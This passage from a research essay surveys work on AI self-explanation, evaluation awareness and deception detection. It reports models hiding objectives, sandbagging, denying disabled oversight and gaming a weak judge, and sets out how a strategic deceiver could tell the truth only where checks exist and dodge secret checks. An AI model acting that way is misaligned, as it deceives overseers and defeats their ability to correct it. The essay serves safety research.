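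Researchers can also measure a network they haven't altered and use the results as labels. Li and colleagues did this with three kinds of question: what kinds of text activate a given feature, what would happen if researchers replaced part of the network's activations, and what would happen without a hint in the prompt.

For the second kind, they take a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and a counterpart about Rome. They run the model on the first sentence but swap in an activation from the second, and see whether the answer changes from "France" to "Italy". If x is the first sentence and x′ the second, the effect is

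d( M(x), M(x with one activation from x′) ),

the same formula as for the auditor's test, with a change to an activation instead of the input. The model in training is told where the swap takes place and receives the swapped-in activation as if it were a word. It has to say whether the output would change and to what.

In each case, the researchers trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to explain Qwen3-8B and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same labels. The table shows how often the whole answer was right.

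| What the model had to predict about Qwen | Qwen, trained | Llama, trained | Qwen, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output after swapping an activation | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| The answer without the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

A human guess would not reach these scores. Untrained Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had balanced the data so that removing it changed the answer in about half. Llama's scores show how much another model can learn from the records, and Qwen's lead over Llama is the evidence of privileged access.

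When describing a feature, the explainer gets only the list of numbers that defines it, so it has no text to guess from. Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own features scored 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to the reference labels. Qwen scored 70.3, and the baseline that copies the closest training example scored 58.5. Llama also learned faster. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen reached 35% of its own.

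But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the family, described these features just as well, at 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 after the researchers taught it to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format. So the advantage on features depends largely on whether the explainer represents similar things with similar activations, and a closely related model has the same advantage as the model itself.

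The labels may also miss what a feature responds to. An automated procedure writes each one by finding a description that fits the texts where the feature is active. If a feature responded to something nobody would think to describe, its label would give the nearest human idea. The trained explainer's descriptions predicted the features' activity slightly better than the reference labels, at 45.1 against 43.3 on one measure. This suggests that the explainer did not just copy the labels' mistakes, though the measure depends on a language model that reads the descriptions.

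### Why two studies disagree about privileged access

Karvonen's team found no such advantage in their CHIVE experiments on the same pair of models. The questions differed, which may explain the result better than any property of the models.

In Li and colleagues' hint test, the answer is a single letter. Qwen can work out the answer it would give without the hint and compare that with its earlier answer. Llama has to predict Qwen's answer, which is hard whenever the two models' knowledge differs. The gap between them was wide, at 90.6% to 71.6%, when the task was only to name the answer Qwen would give, right or wrong. It was much smaller in the Paris and Rome test, at 71.0% to 65.4%, perhaps because both models have learned the capitals.

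CHIVE tests models on questions they can't work out in one step, such as whether renaming two inputs would change how often a mistake turns up across 30 long responses. Binder's models had the same limit, since they could predict a letter of their next answer but not its third word. On this view, both studies are right, because a model has privileged access to short answers that it can compute again, but not to the causes of long ones.

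The training methods also differed, since Li and colleagues adjusted all of Qwen's parameters and Karvonen's team used LoRA. This difference is a weaker explanation, because Llama described its own features equally well with LoRA, at 76.0. It still can't be dismissed, because a network may need to change less to describe a feature supplied from outside than to report on its own decisions. Testing one-word answers and long responses with the same training would be a good way to settle the question, but nobody has yet reported doing so.

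### Models that read activations

All these methods need labels. Activation oracles are meant to answer questions that lack them too. In a post about the method, Anthropic describes copying a language model and training the copy to answer questions about the original's activations. The researchers insert the activations into the copy's input in place of words and ask, for example, whether the text that produced them had a positive tone. They also train the copy to reconstruct the words just before or after the activation, which needs no hand-made labels because those words are already in the text.

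The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks. In one task, a model had been retrained to give hints about a secret word but never say it. The researchers gave the oracle this model's activations and asked, "What is the secret word?" The oracle had not been trained on activations from the retrained model, and someone without the activations couldn't have guessed the word from the question.

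An oracle can still answer from its own reasoning. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several facts about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle might draw that conclusion itself and report it as the model's belief. The question can also suggest an answer. If an oracle is asked whether the model thinks an applicant is wealthy, it may give a plausible reply regardless of what the activations contain. It would then be simulating an outside reader, even though it had access to the model's activations.

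Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed both the question and the known answers. Their method uses two copies of the model. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor turns the paragraphs back into an activation. Training rewards both for getting close to the original. The score is

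1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

The score is 0 for always guessing the mean activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. If guessing the mean leaves an error of 1.0 and the two copies leave an error of 0.3, they score 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Some of the resulting explanations helped researchers find out why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. A person reading those English prompts would have had little reason to guess Russian.

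Unlike the introspection adapter, the method also sometimes identified the common cause of a model's biases. When auditors applied it to a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a similar set of 52 biases, some explanations described a behaviour as a known bias of reward models, the networks that score answers. A system trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not what linked them.

### How a good score allows invented detail

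The reconstruction score measures how much the whole explanation helps the reconstructor, not whether each sentence is true. In one case, the activation came from a passage about Korean historical records, and the explanation wrongly described the passage as referring to a source called *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Because the name belongs to the right subject, this false detail can help the reconstructor produce roughly the right activation, and may even raise the score.

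Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims on the right subject worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences were noisy averages, too weak to identify which sentence in an explanation is wrong. If the reconstructor ignores a detail, removing that detail doesn't change the reconstruction, so training does little to remove it. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training while the score rose.

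The way training begins probably makes invention more likely. The two copies could not learn from scratch, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser then learned to produce these descriptions from activations, and this step alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. It therefore began by learning to reproduce an outsider's guess about a model's thoughts. Later training rewards departures from that guess only where they improve the reconstruction.

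Two other failures could also have produced a high score, but they were less of a problem. The copies might have developed a private code, but paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. The verbaliser might also have copied out the original text, but it produces fewer than 500 tokens and the texts were longer than that.

The researchers trust general themes more than details, and claims that recur across neighbouring words more than isolated ones. They derived these rules by checking claims against the input text. They can't check claims about what the model believes this way, so they can only assume that the same rules hold.

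Researchers can check some claims in an explanation by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", an explanation of its activation mentioned the word in advance. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, reconstructed the activation, and steered the model with the difference. The model switched to rhymes such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This shows that the explanation contained something the model used, but not that its other sentences were true.

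### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity to blackmail him. The model declined to do so. An explanation of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", though the model expressed no suspicion in its written reasoning during that run.

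To measure this across 16 evaluations, the researchers took 50 random words from each response and counted the response as suspicious if the explanation for any of those words mentioned a test. In ten evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as suspicious. In seven of those ten, no response stated a suspicion of being tested. In a sample of 50 ordinary coding sessions, two (4%) counted as suspicious, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

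The rule is sensitive to rare mistakes. If the method wrongly found suspicion in one word out of a thousand, it would flag about 5% of responses. It also missed some real cases in the blackmail test, where the model voiced suspicion more often than the method detected it, partly because 50 words are a small sample of a long response.

Human simulation is also a worry here, because the blackmail story would make many readers suspect a test. The verbaliser could recognise a test-like story in the activations and add the suspicion itself. The researchers therefore rewrote the prompts to look more realistic. Suspicion fell or stayed level in all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences could have been due to chance. However, human readers would also find the more realistic prompts less suspicious.

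The researchers also shifted the activations towards or away from the idea of being in a test, and the measure rose or fell accordingly. This shows that the verbaliser responds to the activations, but a concept that researchers have just added should be easy to read. Together, the results make it likely that the model represents some scenarios as tests without saying so. The results can't show how strongly it believes this, and the researchers recommend the measure only for comparisons.

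### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Most successes of these tools involve something researchers deliberately put into a model. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the tools also help with ordinary behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and asked it to predict whether a specific edit to the prompt would have changed what the model did. Claude could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder, or a list of active features.

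None of the three tools improved the predictor's predictions over reading the transcript alone. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after Claude Fable 5 worked overnight to improve how the predictor used each tool. Karvonen also led the work on activation oracles, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the result.

The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Among the edits that had changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's output included the causal link for only 0.6%. For a loan file, the explanations would mention "postcode" and "decline" but not that one led to the other. If a model has to explain itself from similar traces, it would have little more information than an outsider with the same transcript, which could be another reason why Karvonen's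 team found no privileged access.

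## When the system could deceive its evaluators on purpose

A human simulator misleads people without trying to. Strategic deception is deliberate: the system gives its evaluators a false belief because that belief serves one of its aims. Suppose the loan model has somehow acquired an aim of its own, to steer loans towards certain districts, and that the bank would retrain it if anyone found out. The worry about such a model depends on three conditions:

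1. The system has an aim that a false report would serve.
2. It can predict what its evaluators will believe.
3. It can tell the questions they can check from the ones they can't.

A system that meets all three does best by telling the truth where someone can check and giving the answer people expect everywhere else. If the auditor asks whether the postcode decided a file, the loan model answers yes, because the auditor can rerun the file and would catch a lie. It answers no when asked whether it has any aim besides following the bank's lending policy, because people expect that answer and no rerun would directly show that it is false.

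| Reporter | Questions evaluators can check | Questions they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | True answer | True answer |
| Human simulator | Expected answer | Expected answer |
| Reporter that is truthful only on familiar questions | True answer | Expected answer, out of habit |
| Strategic deceiver | True answer | Expected answer, where it serves the aim |

Ground-truth data cover only questions that evaluators can check. The strategic deceiver and the direct translator answer these questions identically, so both get a perfect score no matter how many the trainers collect.

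A reporter whose truthfulness merely failed to generalise is easier to correct than a strategic deceiver. If the auditor finds a way to measure the influence of cover letters, that reporter will get questions about it wrong, and training can fix its answers. A strategic deceiver would answer those questions truthfully as soon as it realised that the auditor could check them, so the auditor would learn nothing from the new data about the questions it still can't check.

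The human simulator's core skill is predicting what people will believe. A strategic deceiver needs the same skill, but uses it to pursue another goal, so it can depart from the obvious human answer when a different one would serve that goal better. For example, if evaluators would distrust a model that claims to have no faults, the deceiver can admit to a small one.

The deceiver also has to know the truth about itself, or it would fail the checks. Naphade and colleagues call self-monitoring double-edged because a model that can anticipate its own outputs may be able to evade people who monitor its reasoning. Training on known answers could therefore give a model self-knowledge that it would need to deceive its evaluators. But many of the models tested so far explain their own decisions so poorly that they would have little self-knowledge to conceal.

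### An aim that a false report would serve

Perez and Long discuss self-reports that a system makes to gain something, which they consider a more speculative problem than imitation. In their example, a system with no conscious experience tells a user it will feel sad unless the user looks something up for it. The system says this because the help would improve its performance on its task.

Perez and Long argue that such reports could benefit the system because people can't verify or refute a claim about an AI's feelings, and because the claim can strongly influence what people do. They note that a language model's claims to be conscious had already provoked drastic actions by 2023.

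The first proposed remedy is to train the model to be truthful in general, hoping it stays truthful even when lying would serve its goals. But trainers can reward only the true answers they recognise, so a model that lies only when they can't tell would earn the same rewards. The remedy looks more promising if the training comes early, before the model has a goal that lying would serve or can tell which questions its trainers can check.

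The second remedy is to use models that aren't well described as pursuing long-term goals. These could be networks trained only to predict text, or models trained to follow a set procedure step by step instead of producing whatever text earns the most reward. This addresses the first condition directly, but a pure text predictor is also the system most likely to answer as a person would, which brings back the ordinary human simulator. Developers train most commercial assistants with reinforcement learning, so evaluators who used this remedy would be questioning a different model from the one people use.

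### Recognising an evaluation

Pretraining gives every language model a lot of practice at predicting people, so the second condition is already partly met. But a model may lack information about its particular evaluators, such as which logs they keep and which experiments they can run. The third condition depends on the same information.

Some evidence suggests that models can recognise tests. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a range of prompts and asked for the most probable job of the person who would send each one. For prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict a fact, it very often named an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer. It rarely did so for prompts that software developers had written for real products. Larger and newer models also tended to find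 the MASK prompts less plausible.

The researchers acknowledge that asking the question may have given the model the idea. Readings from natural language autoencoders suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested in some cases without being asked, but those readings are noisy.

Even a model that always recognised a test might not meet the third condition, because it must also know which of the test's questions have answers that the evaluators can obtain. A model that suspected the evaluators could check every answer would have a reason to tell the truth throughout.

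### Secretly checking some of the answers

Evaluators can secretly obtain the answers to some questions that look uncheckable, to try to make a system treat any question as one that might be checked. For example, they might plant a preference in a model and then ask about it among many questions whose answers they don't know.

Suppose they secretly hold the answers to 5% of these questions, chosen at random. The system faces 50 questions on which a false answer would serve its aim, and lies on all of them. The chance that the evaluators catch at least one lie is

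1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵⁰ = 92%.

Now suppose the system recognises nine in ten of the secret checks and answers those truthfully. Only 0.5% of the questions can then catch it, and the chance falls to

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁵⁰ = 22%.

| Share of secret checks the system recognises | Chance of catching it over 50 questions | Questions needed for a 92% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 50 |
| Half | 72% | about 100 |
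| Nine in ten | 22% | about 510 |
| 99 in 100 | 2% | about 5,100 |

Disguising the checks well therefore matters more than modestly increasing their number. If the system recognises nine in ten checks, doubling the share of secret answers from 5% to 10% only raises the chance of catching it over 50 questions from 22% to 39%. The system could also lie only on the few occasions that matter most. If it lied just once and recognised none of the checks, the evaluators would have a 5% chance of catching it.

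Catching a false answer doesn't prove deception either, because honest models make mistakes. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, of which the evaluators can secretly check 50. If an honest model gets a tenth of them wrong, the evaluators will find about five errors. If a model also lies on 50 of the 1,000, they will find about seven, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. The checks work better on questions that an honest model would almost never get wrong.

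The evaluators must also decide whether to train the model against the lies they catch. This training may make the model more honest, or it may make it better at recognising secret checks. To tell which has happened, they would need another kind of check that they had kept out of training.

### Training a model to admit its mistakes

Researchers have trained models to be honest on questions with known answers, and then tested them in situations that resemble deliberate deception. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote 385 school-level factual questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer from the assistant and once with a wrong one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replied honestly. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the resulting 770 examples.

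They then gave the model an objective in its system prompt, the instructions an operator writes before the conversation starts, and told it to keep the objective confidential. In one task, the model had to organise a day trip for a user while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. In another, it had to book only American Airlines flights, although they cost far more. After the task, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

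They scored the answers with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of admissions that are correct, and recall is the share of hidden objectives that the model admits to having:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the model admits to 19 of 20 hidden objectives and never claims one it doesn't have, precision is 1, recall is 0.95 and F1 is about 0.97. The untrained model always denied having a hidden objective, so its F1 was 0. After training, its average F1 was 0.98, and it falsely claimed an objective in at most 1% of cases.

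It was harder to get the model to state the objective. The researchers split each objective into three details and counted a detail as revealed only if it came up in at least five of ten interrogations. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the untrained model revealed none. The result held in three of four tasks when the researchers also gave the model an innocent cover story. The model denied more when the interrogation began without a multiple-choice question.

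The training generalised impressively far, from admitting a wrong answer about school science to admitting a secret plan after dozens of steps. But the objective was in the model's prompt, so the model had to read text rather than introspect to answer honestly. The objective was also an instruction, and the training may have taught the model to put answering the user honestly ahead of an operator's demand for secrecy. A system that had acquired an aim of its own in training would have no such text to read, and might have more reason not to disclose the aim.

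Training made the model willing to confess, but it didn't reduce the model's willingness to misbehave or its ability to carry out the hidden objectives and avoid a monitor that read its transcripts.

### Five kinds of dishonest model

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compares many methods on a more varied set of dishonest Claude models. It counts a statement as a lie if the model believes the statement is false, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. By this definition, a model is lying if it says "Toronto" when someone asks it for a wrong answer to "What is the capital of France?"

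| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Picks the wrong option when the user states a harmful purpose | It picks the right one when the question is neutral |
| Password lock | Solves maths problems badly unless the prompt contains a password | It solves them with the password |
| Secret constraint | Follows an instruction written in a cipher and denies knowing of it | It follows the instruction |
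| Hidden goal | Exploits supposed biases in reward models and denies it | Some unusual prompts get it to reveal part of the goal |
| MASK | Contradicts a fact while playing a role, such as a campaign worker | It states the fact correctly without the role |

The researchers did not let any method use labelled examples from these settings. This imitates the situation where honesty matters most, in which evaluators have no answers to train on. Methods could still use examples of honest behaviour in unrelated situations, and the successful training did. It paired prompts that encouraged deception, such as an order to a car-repair assistant to play down brake faults, with replies that confessed to the order or to an earlier lie.

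Across the five settings, the models were honest in 27% of cases before treatment and in 52% after this training. Adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised the figure to 65%. Training on unrelated material such as computer code increased honesty much less, so the improvement was not just a result of the models forgetting how to lie.

The results behind this average varied widely by setting. With training and prompting combined, the models were honest in roughly 80% of cases or more under harm pressure, in MASK and with the secret constraint. They did much worse with the hidden goal, the setting closest to a self-report about an aim. In that setting, honesty training alone got honest answers in 36% of cases, and prompting alone in 10%. An auditor could roughly match honesty training alone, without retraining the model, by adding an honesty prompt, asking four times and looking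 for a single honest answer. That would help only if the auditor could confirm which answer was honest.

Wang and colleagues also tested lie detection by quoting each model's statement back to it in a separate conversation and asking whether the statement was false. With no special training, the average AUROC was 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing. The best honesty methods raised it to 0.88. Models trained to lie in one context often failed to defend the lie in another, which the researchers take as some evidence that coherent deception may not easily arise by default. But by their own account they made little effort to build models that would lie coherently, and a strategic deceiver would recognise its own statement and defend it.

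The labels are also uncertain in some settings. The password-locked model gets the maths wrong in nearly every context, so it may believe its wrong answers. When the researchers had it write the user's next message, it pointed out an error after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the correct ones. In the hidden-goal setting, the researchers weren't sure how well the model knew its own goal, so the best possible score is unknown.

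### Rewarding confessions separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove one motive for lying. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it for a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, reports whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and this does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and receive another for admitting it.

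OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have left about a fifth of its misbehaviour unconfessed. OpenAI attributes most of these failures to confusion, such as over an ambiguous instruction, rather than deliberate concealment.

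The judge had no ground truth about whether the model had followed its instructions. OpenAI points out that if developers knew about every violation, they could penalise the violations and wouldn't need confessions. The method instead assumes that telling the truth is easier than inventing a convincing story.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this with a hard programming task. Suppose an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling them. The reward for the answer then favours cheating. A false denial might also fool the confession judge half the time. But a model that cheated can show exactly how, and checking one specific admission is much easier than searching the whole program for faults. Let a be the chance that the judge accepts a true confession and f the chance that it accepts a false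 denial. Honesty earns more when

a > f.

An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supported this. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by writing a number such as "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

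The judge in that experiment could easily confirm that a sentence had the wrong number of words once the model pointed it out. Commenters on a forum copy of the post by Barak and colleagues objected that the dangerous cases are different. One described misbehaviour that a person would hardly notice, followed by a confession that matches what a person would have said after looking at the visible signs. The commenter thought this could come from scheming or from a habit learned in training, and in both cases the confession is a human simulation.

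Another commenter described such a case, in which the judge would notice some subtle tampering only 0.1% of the time but would misunderstand a true explanation of it 5% of the time. A confession that mentions only trivial faults would then succeed 99.9% of the time, and the full truth 95%. In the inequality, f is larger than a, so the reward favours concealment. This seems to be the method's most serious limit, because f is highest on distinguishing questions, where people expect the false answer.

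Some good replies in the discussion suggested that trainers could plant subtle opportunities to cheat, so that they know about the cheating in advance and can reward a full confession. Like the secret checks, these would fail if the model recognised them. Trainers could also vary how the judge works, since a model that simulates the judge has to guess what the judge can see and an honest model doesn't. One commenter, evidently one of the OpenAI researchers, suggested that honesty in confessions could become a reflex that even a very capable model couldn't suppress. Recognising a check wouldn't help a system with such a reflex, but nobody has shown that the reflex would extend to cases where the judge can't tell whether a confession is honest.

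A confession can be accurate about what a model did and still leave out why. In one test, Barak and colleagues tell the model that the developer won't deploy it if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to sandbag. In many of the confessions counted as failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to avoid crossing the threshold. Models with an introspection adapter likewise reported individual habits but never the aim behind them. Barak and colleagues add that a model might confess honestly to what developers ask about, but not to things they didn't know to ask about.

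### Why a deception detector is hard to validate

A detector would warn evaluators of strategic deception by reading a model's activations or questioning it further. Testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the field lacks such examples, and they see three problems with the ones researchers have used.

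The first problem is that a behaviour can mislead without any strategy behind it. A stick insect deceives birds by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the player thinks the opponent will believe.

Smith and colleagues apply this distinction to a loan-assessment model from a study by Farquhar and colleagues. The model writes a summary of each application, and a second copy of it decides from the summary. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its reason, or it may have acquired a reflex to describe some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a reflex, because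 the training was so narrow, but say only further experiments could settle the question.

Changing what the audience seems to believe would not separate a strategic deceiver from a human simulator. Suppose the auditor tells the loan model that the bank already knows about the model's preference for certain districts. A strategic deceiver might then stop denying the preference, but a human simulator might also confess, because people often do when they have been caught.

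The second problem is role-play. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret agent who must tell the president whether a secure facility is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and calm face before giving the false assurance. MASK would score this as dishonest, but writing a character who lies isn't the same as deceiving the reader.

Third, a prompt may change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept saying so and was very hard to persuade otherwise. It responded differently when they told it to pretend. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed its belief about its identity. If so, a researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie would have trained or tested the detector on an honest mistake.

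One response, taken by Wang and colleagues, is to detect statements that the model knows to be false, regardless of intent. They argue that these are the only falsehoods evaluators could in principle detect from the model alone. They would include every strategic lie that takes the form of a false statement. Smith and colleagues see the value of this approach but reply that it does not resolve the difficulties about belief and role-play. Wang and colleagues also found lie detection harder to research than making models honest, partly because they could not always be confident in their labels.

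Researchers could instead take the labels from the model's chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to mislead its user, researchers can label the case as deception with little doubt. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models, but worry that a detector tested only on such cases may have learned to recognise written plans, and would miss deception that the model never puts into words. They think it is reasonable to train on simple cases in the hope of catching complex ones, but say that researchers can't confirm this works without complex examples.

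Their objection seems right about detectors, but it matters less for tests of self-reports. The auditor can show that "income" is false by rerunning the file, without knowing whether the model was lying, simulating a person or uninformed. Intent matters when the auditor wants to know what else the model might say falsely. A deliberate lie about postcodes would cast doubt on every answer the auditor can't check, while an honest mistake would be little evidence about the model's answers on other subjects.

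### How often current systems meet the conditions

Current systems rarely seem to meet all three conditions at once. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it saw the most worrying behaviour, such as scheming, only in stress tests and adversarial evaluations. In the experiments above, researchers supplied the reason to lie through a prompt or training. The models could often identify their own lies when someone quoted those lies in another conversation.

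Some models reveal their own deception. When Google's Gemma 3 27B picked a wrong answer to hinder a user who claimed to be building a biological weapon, it often went on to explain that it was disrupting the user's plan. According to Smith and colleagues, the most sophisticated deception known in language models still relied on written reasoning that a monitor could read. They add that researchers may have no way to measure deception that doesn't rely on written reasoning, so the lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

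There are also signs of each condition separately. Li, Phuong and Tan cite a study by Meinke and colleagues in which OpenAI's o1 usually kept denying a harmful action, such as disabling an oversight mechanism, when researchers asked about it. In OpenAI's sandbagging test, reported in January 2026, a model deliberately gave wrong answers because of what its developer would do with the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro could often identify prompts that came from safety researchers. None of these results shows one system using all three abilities to protect a lasting aim of its own.

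When a current model gives a false self-report, the cause is therefore usually more likely to be human simulation, sycophancy or a lack of information than strategic deception. But most of the evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the second and third conditions should become easier to meet as models get better at predicting people and recognising tests. Developers have the most direct control over the first condition, because it depends more on what they train a model to pursue.
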